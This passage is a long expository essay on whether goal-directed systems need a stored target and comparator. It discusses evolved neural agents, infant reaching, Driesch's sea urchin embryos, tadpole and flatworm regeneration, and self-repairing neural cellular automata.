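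In 2010, Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery used artificial evolution to find the smallest network that could steer this way in a simulated worm. Two sensory neurons and two neck motor neurons were enough. One sensory neuron responds when the concentration rises, and the other when it falls. They analyzed 77 evolved networks. The motor neurons receive a rhythmic signal that swings the head, and their output levels off at both extremes, so a change in salt affects them more at some points in the swing than at others. If the salt rises as the head swings one way, the rise shifts the balance of the next bend, and the path curves toward the salt. The network has no map of the gradient and no stored direction, and the swinging of the head takes the place of a second sensor.

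In 2013 Izquierdo and Beer built a model closer to the real worm. They searched the worm's known wiring diagram for pathways from the salt-sensing neurons to the neck's motor neurons, simplified what they found, and evolved only the values that the diagram doesn't include, such as connection strengths. Different runs produced different solutions that steered about equally well, so Izquierdo and Beer proposed experiments to find out which one a real worm uses.

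A climbing model also has limits, because real worms do not always climb. In 2013 Hirofumi Kunitomo and colleagues showed that worms move toward the salt concentration at which they were last fed, whether it is higher or lower than where they are. The worm must keep some trace of that concentration, and the trace works as a reference value, which a network that only steers upward does not need.

### Why no comparator evolved

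None of these agents has a separate comparator, partly because of their tasks. For Beer's agent, the rays that meet an object depend on how far the object is to one side, which is the object's position minus the agent's. The agent never needs either position alone, so it doesn't need a part to subtract them. A fly turning into the wind likewise senses the difference between its heading and the wind's direction, and needs its comparator only to hold a remembered direction. Buckley's agents had to keep track of where their sensor was, but they had the light to guide them throughout.

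Like Watt's governor, the agents control something without a comparator, and they can also reach the same end state by various routes. They don't show that a system could work without a comparator when it has to return to a place it can no longer detect. One could test this by evolving agents for that task and then looking for separate parts that hold the present position and the goal.

Iizuka and Di Paolo, in *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, take a stronger position. They built a minimal model of preference from the idea that a preference "is not located anywhere in the agent's cognitive architecture" but constrains behavior and is shaped by it. This idea fits Fitzpatrick's preference for objects of a certain width, which seems to depend on many connections at once. It doesn't fit the fly, whose preferred direction changes with a laser on a particular group of neurons.

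### How an act starts, adjusts and ends

Barandiaran and Rama agree that a goal need not be explicitly encoded anywhere, but they reject the idea that a goal is simply an attractor. First, if wherever an agent ends up counts as its goal, then no agent can fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing is to die. Second, a goal stops attracting an agent once the agent reaches it, whereas the bottom of a bowl keeps attracting a ball. They suggest thinking instead of a ball on an elastic blanket that changes shape as the ball rolls. In this picture, agency lies in the shaping of the surface, not in the ball.

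Their criteria cover the whole course of an act. The act has to begin in relation to the goal. If someone finds a 50-euro note on a walk, the walk was not directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. During the act, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. The outcome must also affect what the agent does next. After success it moves on to something else, and after failure it adjusts what it did, tries another way, or gives up and turns to a different goal. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same program does none of these things.

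Braitenberg's vehicle does poorly by these criteria because it only adjusts. It speeds up as the light gets brighter, so it hits the lamp or drives past it, and reaching the lamp doesn't change what it does next. Beer's agent adjusts during the fall, but then the trial ends. Buckley's agents come closest, since their old way of steering fails when the sensor moves and they change to another. But Barandiaran and Rama would probably not count them. They think the standard for success has to come from a network of habits that the agent maintains and that its failures can damage, and a simulated agent is in the same condition whether it reaches every light or misses them all.

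The theory that Barandiaran and Rama oppose leads to a different conclusion, because it defines a trait's function as what the trait did that natural selection favored. Beer's agent exists because its ancestors caught circles and avoided diamonds, so if artificial evolution is treated the same way, catching circles would be its function. *A Matter of Time* offers a reason to side with Barandiaran and Rama. It distinguishes the norms a system generates from the functions an outside user imposes, and an experimenter wrote the score that decided which agents had descendants. But this argument depends on who did the selecting, and a fly's ancestors didn't choose their selection pressures either.

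Others count a system as goal-directed only if it represents its goal. Okasha suggested that goal-directed processes might share an inner state that represents the end and helps bring it about, and none of these agents clearly has one. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's 2003 paper, the philosopher Andy Clark explains why people, at least, seem to need such states. Beer had written that his network does not really "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, because the distinction arises only as the network, body and environment interact. Clark considers agents that do know the difference and still act wrongly. A person reads and understands a sign saying not to flush a broken toilet, and flushes anyway. A child playing the circle game might see that a move is a mistake while making it. Clark thinks one way to describe these cases is that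 the person represents the goal, but habit or the dynamics of the body overrides it.

This is a good argument that some agents have represented goals, and that an account which treats neurons, bodies and objects alike could miss them. Clark allows that the representation might lie partly outside the brain, as when people count on their fingers. But he doesn't try to show that an agent without a represented goal has no goal. On Clark's account, Beer's agent has no gap between what it judges and what it does, so nothing it does could be a mistake by its own judgment.

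Infants are a harder case for both views. An experimenter hides a toy several times at place A, and an infant between 8 and 12 months old finds it each time. Then the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Infants who move to the other side of the table before the toy is hidden at B succeed, because the reach they practiced now takes them to B.

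Esther Thelen and colleagues modeled this in 2001 with a field of activation that covers the possible places to reach. As Zednik explains, activity at each point fades by itself, and three inputs drive it: the layout of the table, the sight of the hiding, and a trace of earlier reaches. Neighboring points also affect one another, more effectively in older infants. The arm moves when the activity at some point passes a threshold. If the effect of seeing the toy hidden at B fades during the delay, the trace of earlier reaches to A can send the arm there instead.

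Barandiaran and Rama count the infant's search as goal-directed and explain the error as a failure of coordination between the reach and the goal of getting the toy. The model produces the same error, though no part of it represents the toy. Someone who accepts the model and thinks a goal must be represented must therefore either find a representation of the toy outside the model or deny that the infant is looking for the toy.

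## Embryos and tadpoles that correct their shape

A young embryo can grow into a normal animal after an experimenter has removed half of it. Biologists disagree about whether anything inside the embryo represents the finished animal, much as philosophers disagree about the infant and the toy. The dispute goes back to Hans Driesch, who set out in 1891 to confirm a colleague's theory and refuted it instead.

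Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-cell frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. He concluded that an embryo is like a mosaic, in which each cell can form only its own part of the animal.

Driesch used sea urchins and separated the two cells instead of killing one. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch shook about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little seawater for five minutes, which separated only about ten cells. He repeated this until he had about fifty separated cells, and thirty of them survived the first few divisions.

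At first the cells did what Roux would have predicted. A normal sea urchin embryo of 16 cells has eight medium-sized cells, four large ones and four small ones. Each of Driesch's single cells produced half of that: four, two and two. By evening the half-embryo had become an open hemisphere of about 200 cells, and its edges were starting to bend inward. The next morning Driesch found a small but complete hollow ball. He still expected it to grow half a gut, but it grew a whole one and then became a whole larva, normal except for its size.

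In another experiment he pressed embryos between glass plates, so that the cells divided into a flat sheet and the nuclei were next to different nuclei than usual. These embryos also grew into normal larvae.

Driesch asked what sort of machine could do this. Since a piece of a young embryo can produce the whole larva, that piece would have to contain the complete machine. But he could have cut the embryo elsewhere, or taken a larger or smaller piece, so every one of these overlapping pieces would have to contain the complete machine too. He reasoned that no machine could still work after its parts were removed or rearranged at will, and concluded that physics and chemistry alone cannot explain development. He called the missing factor entelechy, borrowing Aristotle's word for something that has its end in itself.

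The argument assumes that a machine is a fixed arrangement of parts spread across the embryo. Nearly every cell carries a full copy of the genes, which Driesch did not know, so some of the machinery is complete in each piece. This alone does not explain how cells in a half-sized embryo form the right parts, because the right part depends on where a cell is in the whole. Driesch compared the cells to workmen who can finish a bridge when some of them fall ill because any of them can do any job, but workmen can do this only because they see what is missing.

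Roux's frog experiment may have been an accidental false-input test. The dead cell stayed attached, so the surviving cell may have grown into half an embryo because it was still touching a neighbor. The American biologist T. H. Morgan repeated the experiment and turned some of the eggs over afterward. In those eggs, the surviving cell could form a whole embryo even with the dead cell attached, so the arrangement of material inside the living cell also matters. In 1910 Jesse McClendon reproduced Driesch's result in frogs.

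### An end that does not depend on the start

Von Bertalanffy's standard example of equifinality was Driesch's sea urchins, in which a normal larva can develop from a whole egg, half of a divided egg, or two eggs fused together. In *General System Theory* (1968), he argued that open systems, which exchange material with their surroundings, can reach the same end state from different starting points without the entelechy Driesch had proposed.

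The simplest case is

x′ = E − kx

where x is the amount of some substance in a cell, E is the rate at which the substance comes in, and k is the fraction that the cell loses per hour. The amount stops changing when kx equals E, so it ends at E/k. This is the unheated shed's equation with E/k as the resting point, so the effect of the start fades in the same way. Let E be 10 units per hour and k be 0.5 per hour, so that the end value is 20. A cell that starts with 4 units has 17.8 after four hours and 19.9 after ten. A cell that starts with 30 has 21.4 after four hours and 20.1 after ten.

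In a sealed flask, by contrast, the end state depends on the total amount at the start. Suppose the flask contains two substances that turn into each other at equal rates. If it starts with 10 units in total, it ends with 5 of each, and if it starts with 30, it ends with 15 of each.

According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Equifinality*, Bertalanffy thought equifinality could distinguish organisms from physical devices, but computer models have blurred the distinction. A bathtub with a running tap and an open drain also blurs it, because it is an open system that is not alive.

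His reply defeats Driesch's inference from equifinality to a nonphysical cause, but it leaves open whether anything in the system senses its state. With these numbers, his equation describes both the rewired room, which responds to a thermometer's reading, and a cell that merely leaks. The equation's variable, x, is also only an amount, so it doesn't describe a larva's shape.

### A gradient that fits itself to the tissue

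In the late 1960s the biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells form different parts according to the concentration of a signaling substance, called a morphogen, that spreads from one end of the tissue. If the tissue breaks the morphogen down at a steady rate, its concentration at distance x from the source is

C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ)

where C₀ is the concentration at the source and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37 percent. λ depends on how fast the morphogen spreads and breaks down, but not on the length of the tissue.

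This model does not explain Driesch's whole larvae. In a tissue 400 micrometers long, with C₀ at 100 and λ at 87 micrometers, the concentration is 10 in the middle and 1 at the far end. If the tissue is cut in half, the concentration at the new far end is still 10, so the cells there form what belongs in the middle. The tissue makes half a pattern, as Roux's frog embryo did.

In 2010 Danny Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai described how a second substance, the expander, could adjust the gradient. The expander spreads through the whole tissue and lengthens the gradient, for example by slowing the morphogen's breakdown. Cells make it only where the morphogen concentration is below some threshold, say 1. At first the gradient is short, so the cells at the far end are below the threshold and make expander. The expander accumulates and lengthens the gradient until the morphogen concentration at the far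 end reaches 1 and expander production stops.

Now cut the tissue in half. The new far end stands at 10, so no cell makes any expander. What is left slowly breaks down, and the gradient shortens until the concentration at the new end is about 1 again. In a tissue of length L with threshold T, the gradient therefore settles at

λ = L/ln(C₀/T)

which is 87 micrometers for the whole tissue and 43 for the half. The concentration in the middle is 10 in both, so both form the whole pattern.

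Frog embryos seem to have such a mechanism. An embryo can still grow into a small, well-proportioned larva after its belly half is surgically removed. In 2013 Hidehiko Inomata and colleagues reported that this depends on two proteins, Chordin and Sizzled. Chordin spreads from the back of the embryo, and the embryo quickly breaks it down. Sizzled, which comes from the belly side, protects Chordin and so extends its reach, while Chordin limits the production of Sizzled.

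The expander mechanism is often contrasted with the idea that cells aim at a target, but it is not passive. Cells at the far end sense the morphogen concentration and respond to it, and the expander works much like the running total in a cruise control. If an experimenter triggered the morphogen receptors at the far end, the cells there would stop making expander, and the pattern should shrink toward the source even though the tissue's length had not changed. The threshold is a reference value for one concentration at one end of the tissue, and it does not store the shape of the larva.

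### Returning to a path

An embryo's correct shape keeps changing as it grows, so an embryo that corrects itself returns to a path of development. The British biologist Conrad Waddington called this "homeorhesis" to distinguish it from homeostasis, the return to a state. A child who grows slowly during an illness often grows unusually fast afterward, catching up to the height she would have reached without the illness.

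Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, which he called the epigenetic landscape. Each valley is a path toward a particular type of tissue. A small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, and it rolls back to the valley floor farther downhill. Near a fork, the same push can send it into a different valley permanently.

The landscape shows only where development goes. Either a control loop or a passive process could shape its valleys, so development isn't necessarily passive just because the ball senses nothing. The expander loop would appear as a steep-sided valley.

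### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

In 2012 Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Michael Levin disturbed a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*, which altered the voltage across the embryos' cell membranes. Many of the tadpoles had deformed faces. The experimenters tracked the positions of facial structures as the tadpoles grew and found that the jaws and the branchial arches, which support the gills, largely returned to their normal shapes and places.

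Ordinary growth can produce some of this apparent correction. An eye measuring 300 by 360 micrometers has an axis ratio of 1.2. If both axes grew by 600 micrometers, the ratio would fall to 1.07 without any correction. However, Vandenberg and her colleagues found that misplaced structures moved in ways that differed significantly from their normal movements. They suggested that facial structures measure their position relative to nearby organs and adjust it.

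Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, tested whether tadpoles' ability to correct craniofacial deformities depends on the cause. They exposed separate groups of embryos for a limited time to ethanol, the drug thioridazine or the drug ICI 118,551, and injected a fourth group with a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They compared each group with untreated tadpoles at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and at stage 49, still before metamorphosis.

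The thioridazine group recovered best. The angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head differed from normal by more than 10 degrees on average at stage 45, and by less than 3 at stage 49. The error in the shape of the left eye, measured with the same kind of ratio as in the example above, fell from 0.20 to 0.07. More than 60 percent of these tadpoles had severely malformed cartilage at stage 45, and 13 percent did at stage 49. In the ethanol group, this share fell from 24 to 12 percent. In the injected group, the share with any noticeable malformation fell from about 80 to 43 percent.

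The drug ICI 118,551 left 90 to 98 percent of tadpoles with severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues infer that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing cartilage but cannot replace a missing piece. The other groups did not always improve either. Some tadpoles corrected only one eye. In the injected group, the right corner of the mouth moved closer to its normal angle while the left corner moved away from it.

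Thyroid hormone, which drives metamorphosis, is not responsible for the correction, since a drug that blocks the hormone's production did not stop it. The gene for another hormone, prolactin, was three times as active as normal in the brains of the thioridazine group at stage 45 and five times as active at stage 47. Pergolide, a drug that should lower prolactin, stopped the nostrils from correcting, but the eyes still corrected.

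The rise in prolactin may be a leftover effect of thioridazine, which itself raises prolactin, rather than the tadpole's response to its misshapen face. Pergolide also shifted the nostrils of normal tadpoles, which suggests that prolactin helps to maintain faces in general. Two enzymes that break down the material around cells, which tissue must do to change shape, became more active even in the group that never recovered. Prolactin and the enzymes therefore seem more likely to help reshape the face than to detect that it is misshapen.

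*Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025) compares thioridazine with ivermectin, two drugs that deform the cartilage but leave it in place. After thioridazine, the angle of the mouth returned to normal by stage 49, although parts of the lower jaw were still too narrow. After ivermectin, the defects persisted or got worse. One part of the lower jaw worsened in every animal, and the eyes were normally shaped at stage 45 but misshapen by stage 49. So a deformed face can fail to recover even when no cartilage is missing. The comparison used a single round of 24 to 30 animals per treatment.

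Thioridazine also produced extra, disorganized nerve branches, while ivermectin produced too few nerves. Jones and colleagues suggest that nerves may help to start or guide the remodeling, which would make them a candidate for the missing sensor. The evidence so far is only correlational, and the ivermectin group's nerves partly recovered while their faces did not.

### Flatworms that regrow the wrong end

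A planarian flatworm can regrow its whole body from a piece. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut off the worms' heads and tails and put the middle pieces in octanol for three days. Octanol blocks gap junctions, the channels that connect neighboring cells electrically. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end, and most of the others grew into normal-looking worms.

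When the experimenters cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, about a quarter of the new pieces grew two heads. Before this second cut, the worms had normal tissues, stem cell distribution and activity in the genes that distinguish head from tail, but the pattern of voltage across their bodies was different. Reversing the voltage change with another drug made later pieces grow normally again. In *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017), Durant describes the voltage gradients as "a kind of pattern memory" and as a switch.

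*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports, from earlier work, that two-headed worms remain two-headed when cut again in plain water, long after the octanol has gone. The same review describes a drug that shifts the voltage the other way and produces worms with no head.

*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a 2015 study of another flatworm, found that pieces of the worm briefly exposed to octanol could grow heads shaped like those of three other species. The heads returned to the species' normal shape over the following weeks.

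### Two readings

Levin, who took part in both the tadpole and the flatworm experiments, treats the normal anatomy as a set point, like a thermostat setting. In his view, cells detect differences between the body and this target and act until they have corrected them. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that the target can change while the genes stay the same, citing deer antlers as a further case. If a deer injures one branch of its antlers, extra tines grow at the same place in later years, although the injured antler has fallen off. Something in the scalp must have stored the location for months.

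*Bioelectric networks*, a later paper of his, describes newts with artificially enlarged cells. Their kidney tubules are as wide as usual because fewer cells form the wall. When the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. This shows that a fixed number of cells does not determine the width. A local distance could determine it, rather than a plan of the whole newt.

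The rival explanation doesn't require a stored anatomy. Gradients that rescale can explain how half an embryo develops into a whole larva, and simulated cells that respond only to their neighbors can regrow a damaged picture. For flatworms, the rival explanation is that chemical signals switch each wound to form either a head or a tail. In 2008 Christian Petersen and Peter Reddien showed that flatworms grow heads in place of tails when beta-catenin, a gene in a signaling pathway, is silenced.

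The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger also argued, in a blog post, that Levin exaggerates the role of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) replies that the results from Levin's laboratory justify further tests. It adds that Levin defends talk of minds and goals as a practical way to make good predictions. That defense is reasonable, but a description can predict well even if nothing in the cells matches it, just as saying that a pendulum "wants" to hang straight down predicts where it will come to rest.

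The normal-looking flatworms are hard to explain with a simple switch between two bodies, because they had the usual body and an altered state at the same time. The thermostat comparison also fits poorly. If the setting were "two heads," a one-headed worm should have started to grow a second head at once, but it did so only after a cut, about a quarter of the time. Levin's reading therefore has to assume that the cells use the target only after an injury, and that the target makes a second head possible but not certain.

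The tadpoles raise a different problem for the idea that voltage carries the target. The 2012 treatment altered the embryos' voltage, yet most of the facial structures returned to normal. Ivermectin also affects voltage, but the faces of tadpoles treated with it got worse. Unless someone measures the target independently, one can explain any outcome, including these two, by saying that the treatment either left the target intact or rewrote it. Defenders of the equilibrium-point hypothesis had the same freedom when they said the brain's commands must have changed.

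Levin also uses the language of attractors. In *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, Fields and Levin describe both evolution and development as searches in rugged landscapes with many attractors. Levin disagrees with Driesch's view that physics and chemistry could not fully explain development. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) write that the abilities of cells seem unlike those of machines, but that biochemical, biophysical and bioelectrical events implement these abilities.

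### Why a lasting change fits both

Let x describe the state of a wound, with −1 for a tail and 1 for a head, and suppose that

x′ = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Anything below 0 moves to −1 and anything above 0 moves to 1, so there are two attractors with a boundary at 0. Suppose x starts at −1 and a drug adds a constant push of 1 to the rate. If the push lasts for one unit of time, x reaches about −0.3 and then falls back to −1. If it lasts for two units, x reaches about 0.8 and continues to 1, where it stays after the drug is gone. This two-unit treatment is brief, but its effect is permanent because it moves the wound into the other basin.

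Now suppose instead that the cells compare x with a stored target r:

x′ = k(r − x)

If the treatment changes r from −1 to 1, x again ends at 1 and stays there. But something must keep r at 1 after the drug is gone. A computer memory cell keeps its value with a circuit that has two stable states, and writing to the cell pushes the circuit from one basin into the other. A target that a brief treatment can rewrite is thus itself a system with more than one attractor. The lasting change shows that the worm has a memory, but not whether its cells compare the remembered state with the body or whether that state simply determines what happens at the next wound, as a lawn sprinkler's timer determines when the water runs.

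### Turning the dial a little

A useful experiment would shift the boundary in a flatworm's voltage pattern, the supposed target, by a tenth of the body's length, then by two tenths, and cut the worm each time. If the pattern sets anatomy as a dial sets temperature, the new parts should shift roughly in proportion. If the treatment only pushes the worm between basins of attraction, the results should jump among a few bodies. The results so far look more like jumps, since the worms grow one head or two, or heads shaped like those of known species. The antlers look more like a dial, since an injury can occur anywhere along a branch.

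A graded result would still show only that the worm stores a value. Showing that cells compare this value with the body would require a test that gives them a false input. Suppose the position of a tadpole's eye depends on a signal from the nostrils, as the 2012 proposal of measuring against nearby organs might suggest. An implant that releases the signal from the wrong place should then make a normal eye leave its normal position and stop where the false signal matches the target. If the eye's position instead depends on a plan of the whole face, other landmarks should limit the error, and moving several signals together should move the eye further than moving one.

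In the fly, experimenters could change the heading and the goal separately because they knew which neurons carried each. The flatworm experiments changed something that may be a goal, and the tadpole experiments changed the body itself. To run the false-input test on a face, biologists would first have to find the signal that cells use to detect where the eye is.

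## Patterns in cellular automata that repair themselves

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with a value. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of nearby cells, and every cell follows the same rule. The program contains the whole rule, whereas a tadpole's cells respond to signals that biologists have yet to identify.

In the Game of Life, the most famous cellular automaton, a cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and dies otherwise. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Four live cells that form a square stay as they are, since each has three live neighbors and no dead cell beside them has more than two. If someone kills one of the four, the other three each still have two live neighbors, so they survive, and the empty corner has three, so it comes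 to life and the square repairs itself in one step. If someone kills two, the remaining two have only one live neighbor each, and the pattern dies out.

The square is an attractor with a small basin, and nothing in the program stores a square or compares the grid with one. Each cell does compare its count of live neighbors with 2 and 3, but those numbers concern only its neighbors, and the same rule also supports patterns that blink or travel across the grid.

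### Growing a lizard from one cell

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and Levin (2020) started with a picture and had a computer find a rule that grows it, whereas nobody designed the Game of Life to repair squares. A small neural network replaces the written rule.

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its color and opacity, and the other twelve, the hidden numbers, have no fixed meaning. At each step a cell takes in its own numbers and the rate at which each one changes, from left to right and from top to bottom, across the 3-by-3 block around it. That makes 48 inputs. The network f turns them into 16 changes:

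new state = old state + f(48 inputs)

Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000 adjustable parameters. At each step, a random half of the cells update. The program clears any cell whose block contains no sufficiently opaque cell, so nothing can grow far from the pattern.

Training begins with a single live cell on an empty grid. The program runs the rule for 64 to 96 steps and then calculates

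loss = average of (grown value − target value)²

over the color and opacity values. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. In the models that Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, trained this way, a lizard 40 cells across grew in about 50 steps.

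The first models grew their picture but did not reliably keep it. Some patterns grew without limit and others decayed, although a few were almost stable. This happened because the loss was computed only once, between steps 64 and 96. A pattern that passed through the shape of a lizard at step 80 on its way to becoming something else scored as well as one that stopped there.

Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore changed the starting points. They kept a pool of patterns from earlier runs and started most runs from these, so that a lizard that had already grown had to remain a lizard for another 64 to 96 steps. One run in each batch still started from a single cell, to keep training growth. In a third version, they also erased a circular patch from some patterns before the run, and the rule had to restore the lizard. Training only from a single cell shapes one path from one start, while training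 on the pool makes the end state stable and training on damage widens its basin of attraction.

*Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?* (Zuo, Shi and Liu, 2026) compared models trained only on growth, models trained only to persist and models trained on damage, using ten models of each kind and pictures of a flower and a heart. After 96 steps, all thirty models had grown their picture accurately. After 4,096 steps, eight of the ten models trained only on growth had lost it, while all the models trained to persist or on damage still had it. Zuo and colleagues also damaged the patterns. Eighty steps later, the models trained on damage had removed an average of 85 percent of the resulting error for the flower and 99 percent for the heart. The models trained only to persist had barely changed the error, and in those trained only on growth it had increased by 46 percent.

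Repair can also appear without training for it. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that persistent models often develop some ability to regenerate, and Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* describes a butterfly that regrew a wing without being trained to. On average, Zuo and colleagues' persistent models showed almost no such ability. Their two pictures were simple, and there were only five models for each picture and kind of training, but the result suggests that repair is unreliable when training doesn't include it.

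### Where the target went

The loss is a comparator. It subtracts a target value from the present value, and the difference drives the correction. But the loss is part of the training program, and it corrects the parameters, not the lizard. In the equations of *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026), the target picture appears only in the loss, not in the update rule. If someone deleted the picture after training, the lizard would still regrow its tail. Similarly, a potter can check a bowl against a template while shaping it, and a ball will roll to the right place in the finished bowl without the template.

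The trained network may be large enough to contain the picture in some other form, since it has about 8,000 parameters and the lizard consists of 6,400 numbers (40 × 40 × 4). But a cell's inputs don't include its position, so it can't look up what color it should be. It receives only the numbers in its 3-by-3 block, although the hidden ones may carry information from farther away.

Within those limits, the network must do something like comparing. Its output has to be close to zero in a finished lizard, or the picture would drift, and at the edge of a wound it has to produce changes that fill the gap. The lizard resembles the rewired room in this respect, which settles at 20 degrees although no part holds that number. We can see by inspecting the automaton that it has no distinct comparator for the picture, but it is harder to see how its 8,000 parameters distinguish the edge of a wound from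 the edge of the lizard.

Experimenters can also build an automaton that stores the picture. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which Sebastian Risi, Levin and Benedikt Hartl gave a neural cellular automaton a memory that could hold the pattern pixel by pixel. When they trained it only to reproduce a pattern, it stored the pattern in the memory and made little use of the network. When they added noise during training, it relied more on the network, because the network could develop ways to resist the noise. So a finished picture doesn't show whether it came from a stored copy or from a rule without one.

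*Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) describes a case in between. One network grows all ten digits from the same single cell, and an extra input selects the digit. After the experimenters deleted half of a digit's active pixels, the digit recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps. Changing the input changes the end state, but the input only identifies the digit. The shape of a 7, for example, is still stored somewhere in the shared parameters.

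Random updating, like the target, may matter mainly during training. Risi thinks this kind of unpredictability helps make the patterns robust. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, all ten models trained with random updates grew their picture accurately, compared with three of ten trained with every cell updating at every step. The ten trained with random updates then held their picture for 4,096 steps without any randomness. Random updating may not be essential even in training, because four further attempts without it succeeded when the parameters changed more slowly.

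### Intruders in the lizard

*Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) attributes bodies' ability to keep their shape to feedback loops that must "recognize deviations from a correct target morphology." No part of the trained lizard does this for the whole shape, since each cell responds only to the block of cells around it. The paper's experiments show how far those local responses can be misled.

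In one experiment, cells with a different rule replaced some of the cells in the lizard pattern. The original cells kept their rule, so the new cells could influence them only through the values that neighbors read. The new cells were trained to make the tail disappear. With a tenth of the cells replaced, the tail vanished in some runs and only shrank in others, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable. Turning the lizard red required replacing 60 percent of the cells, and a handful of the original cells then turned red too.

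In another experiment, the program multiplied the 16 numbers of every living cell by the same matrix at every step. A suitable matrix removed the tail, which grew back as soon as the multiplication stopped.

Neither experiment is quite a false-input test. The second changes the real state of every cell, as a steady push would. The first comes closer, because the intruding cells send misleading values to cells whose rule is intact, but the intruding cells are also part of the lizard that the other cells are reading.

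### The same picture in a different state

Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, studied a gecko pattern that switches between green and blue when it receives a signal. When they blanked out the middle of a blue gecko, it regrew its shape but turned green, and it stayed green until the next signal. If a stored setting of "blue" had survived the damage, the gecko should have returned to blue. In this automaton, the gecko's colour depends only on which attractor the cells are in, and the damage pushed them into the green attractor's basin.

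A system can also return to the right picture without returning to the same state. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained three models of the green gecko and ran them with every cell updating at every step. All three kept cycling through slightly different states, with changes too small to see, although people had often assumed that such patterns come to rest. After a little random noise, the models shown in the paper returned to their original cycles. After the loss of a large circular patch, the picture always came back, but some runs settled into a different cycle. In one model, this second cycle was an average distance of 0.6 from the first, whereas a run that returned to the original ended up within 0.0009 of it.

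Kvalsund and Stovold can't say whether the second cycle is a separate attractor or another stable motion inside the same basin. Either way, the training loss depends only on the four numbers for color and opacity, so many settings of the twelve hidden numbers can produce the same picture. The gecko is equifinal in color and opacity but not in the hidden numbers.

The hidden numbers also change far from the damage. In Masumori and colleagues' lizards, they kept fluctuating after the picture had settled, even without random updates. The lizards recovered significantly less well when the experimenters prevented small changes, but not larger ones, in cells beyond a certain distance from the damage. Repair therefore involves more than the cells at the edge of the damage, although no cell senses anything beyond its own block.

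### Hiding part of the world

Lenia, a cellular automaton that Bert Chan introduced in 2019, has no training target. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, it takes a weighted average of the values around it within some radius, with weights that depend only on distance. A fixed function turns this average into a change in the cell's value, typically an increase if the average is near a set level and a decrease if it is much higher or lower. With the right settings, some starting patterns glide across the grid and keep their shape.

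Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested how four of these patterns respond when they cannot sense part of their surroundings. They masked regions of the grid and computed each cell's average from the visible cells alone, dividing by the total weight of those cells. Suppose the visible cells contribute 0.12 to a cell's average and carry 80 percent of the weight. Its computed average is then 0.12/0.8, or 0.15, but if the masked area is empty, the true average is 0.12.

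This is a false-input test, because the mask changes what a cell takes in without changing any cell's value. Cool and colleagues placed each pattern at the center of ten environments with differently shaped masks, started it in each of 360 directions, and ran it for 2,000 steps, for a total of 14,400 runs. Three of the four patterns turned away from the masked regions. O2u traveled straight until the areas its cells average over began to overlap a mask, then turned more sharply as it got closer. K6s often slid along the mask's edge, as did K4s, which sometimes collapsed into a different, pulsating shape before setting off in the opposite direction. The fourth pattern, S1s, usually died when it met a mask.

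Cool and colleagues call this behavior "agnosiophobia," fear of the unknown, but the pattern may be responding to an inflated reading. Leaving out the masked cells gives the same result as filling them with the average of the visible ones, so a pattern next to a masked stretch of empty grid responds as if something were there. It receives no signal that information is missing. If the masked cells counted as zero, the reading would be correct while the region was empty, and the pattern should not turn until it began to enter the region. Cool and colleagues tried only one kind of mask, so their experiment doesn't show whether missing information or the inflated reading causes the turn.

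A response to a false reading is also weaker evidence of sensing in a program than in a room. Every cellular automaton works by reading values, so false readings can affect any of them. Zuo and colleagues analyze a grid on which a quantity spreads out as heat spreads through a metal plate. A programmer could mask cells there and change how the simulated heat flows, although no part of a real plate senses temperature. In Powers's seesaw example, energy distinguishes a sensed reading from a force, but Lenia has no energy, so that distinction does not apply.

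### Partial equifinality

Cool and colleagues next placed a permanent 3-by-3-cell mask on each cell of a pattern's body in turn. They recorded how long the pattern took to recover, how distorted it became, and how far its heading changed. To decide whether it had recovered, they sorted its cell values from highest to lowest and compared the list with a typical one. This measure deliberately ignores position and direction. It also ignores how the values are arranged, so a scrambled pattern would pass, but they found that it reliably distinguishes an intact pattern from an empty grid, runaway growth or a change into another shape.

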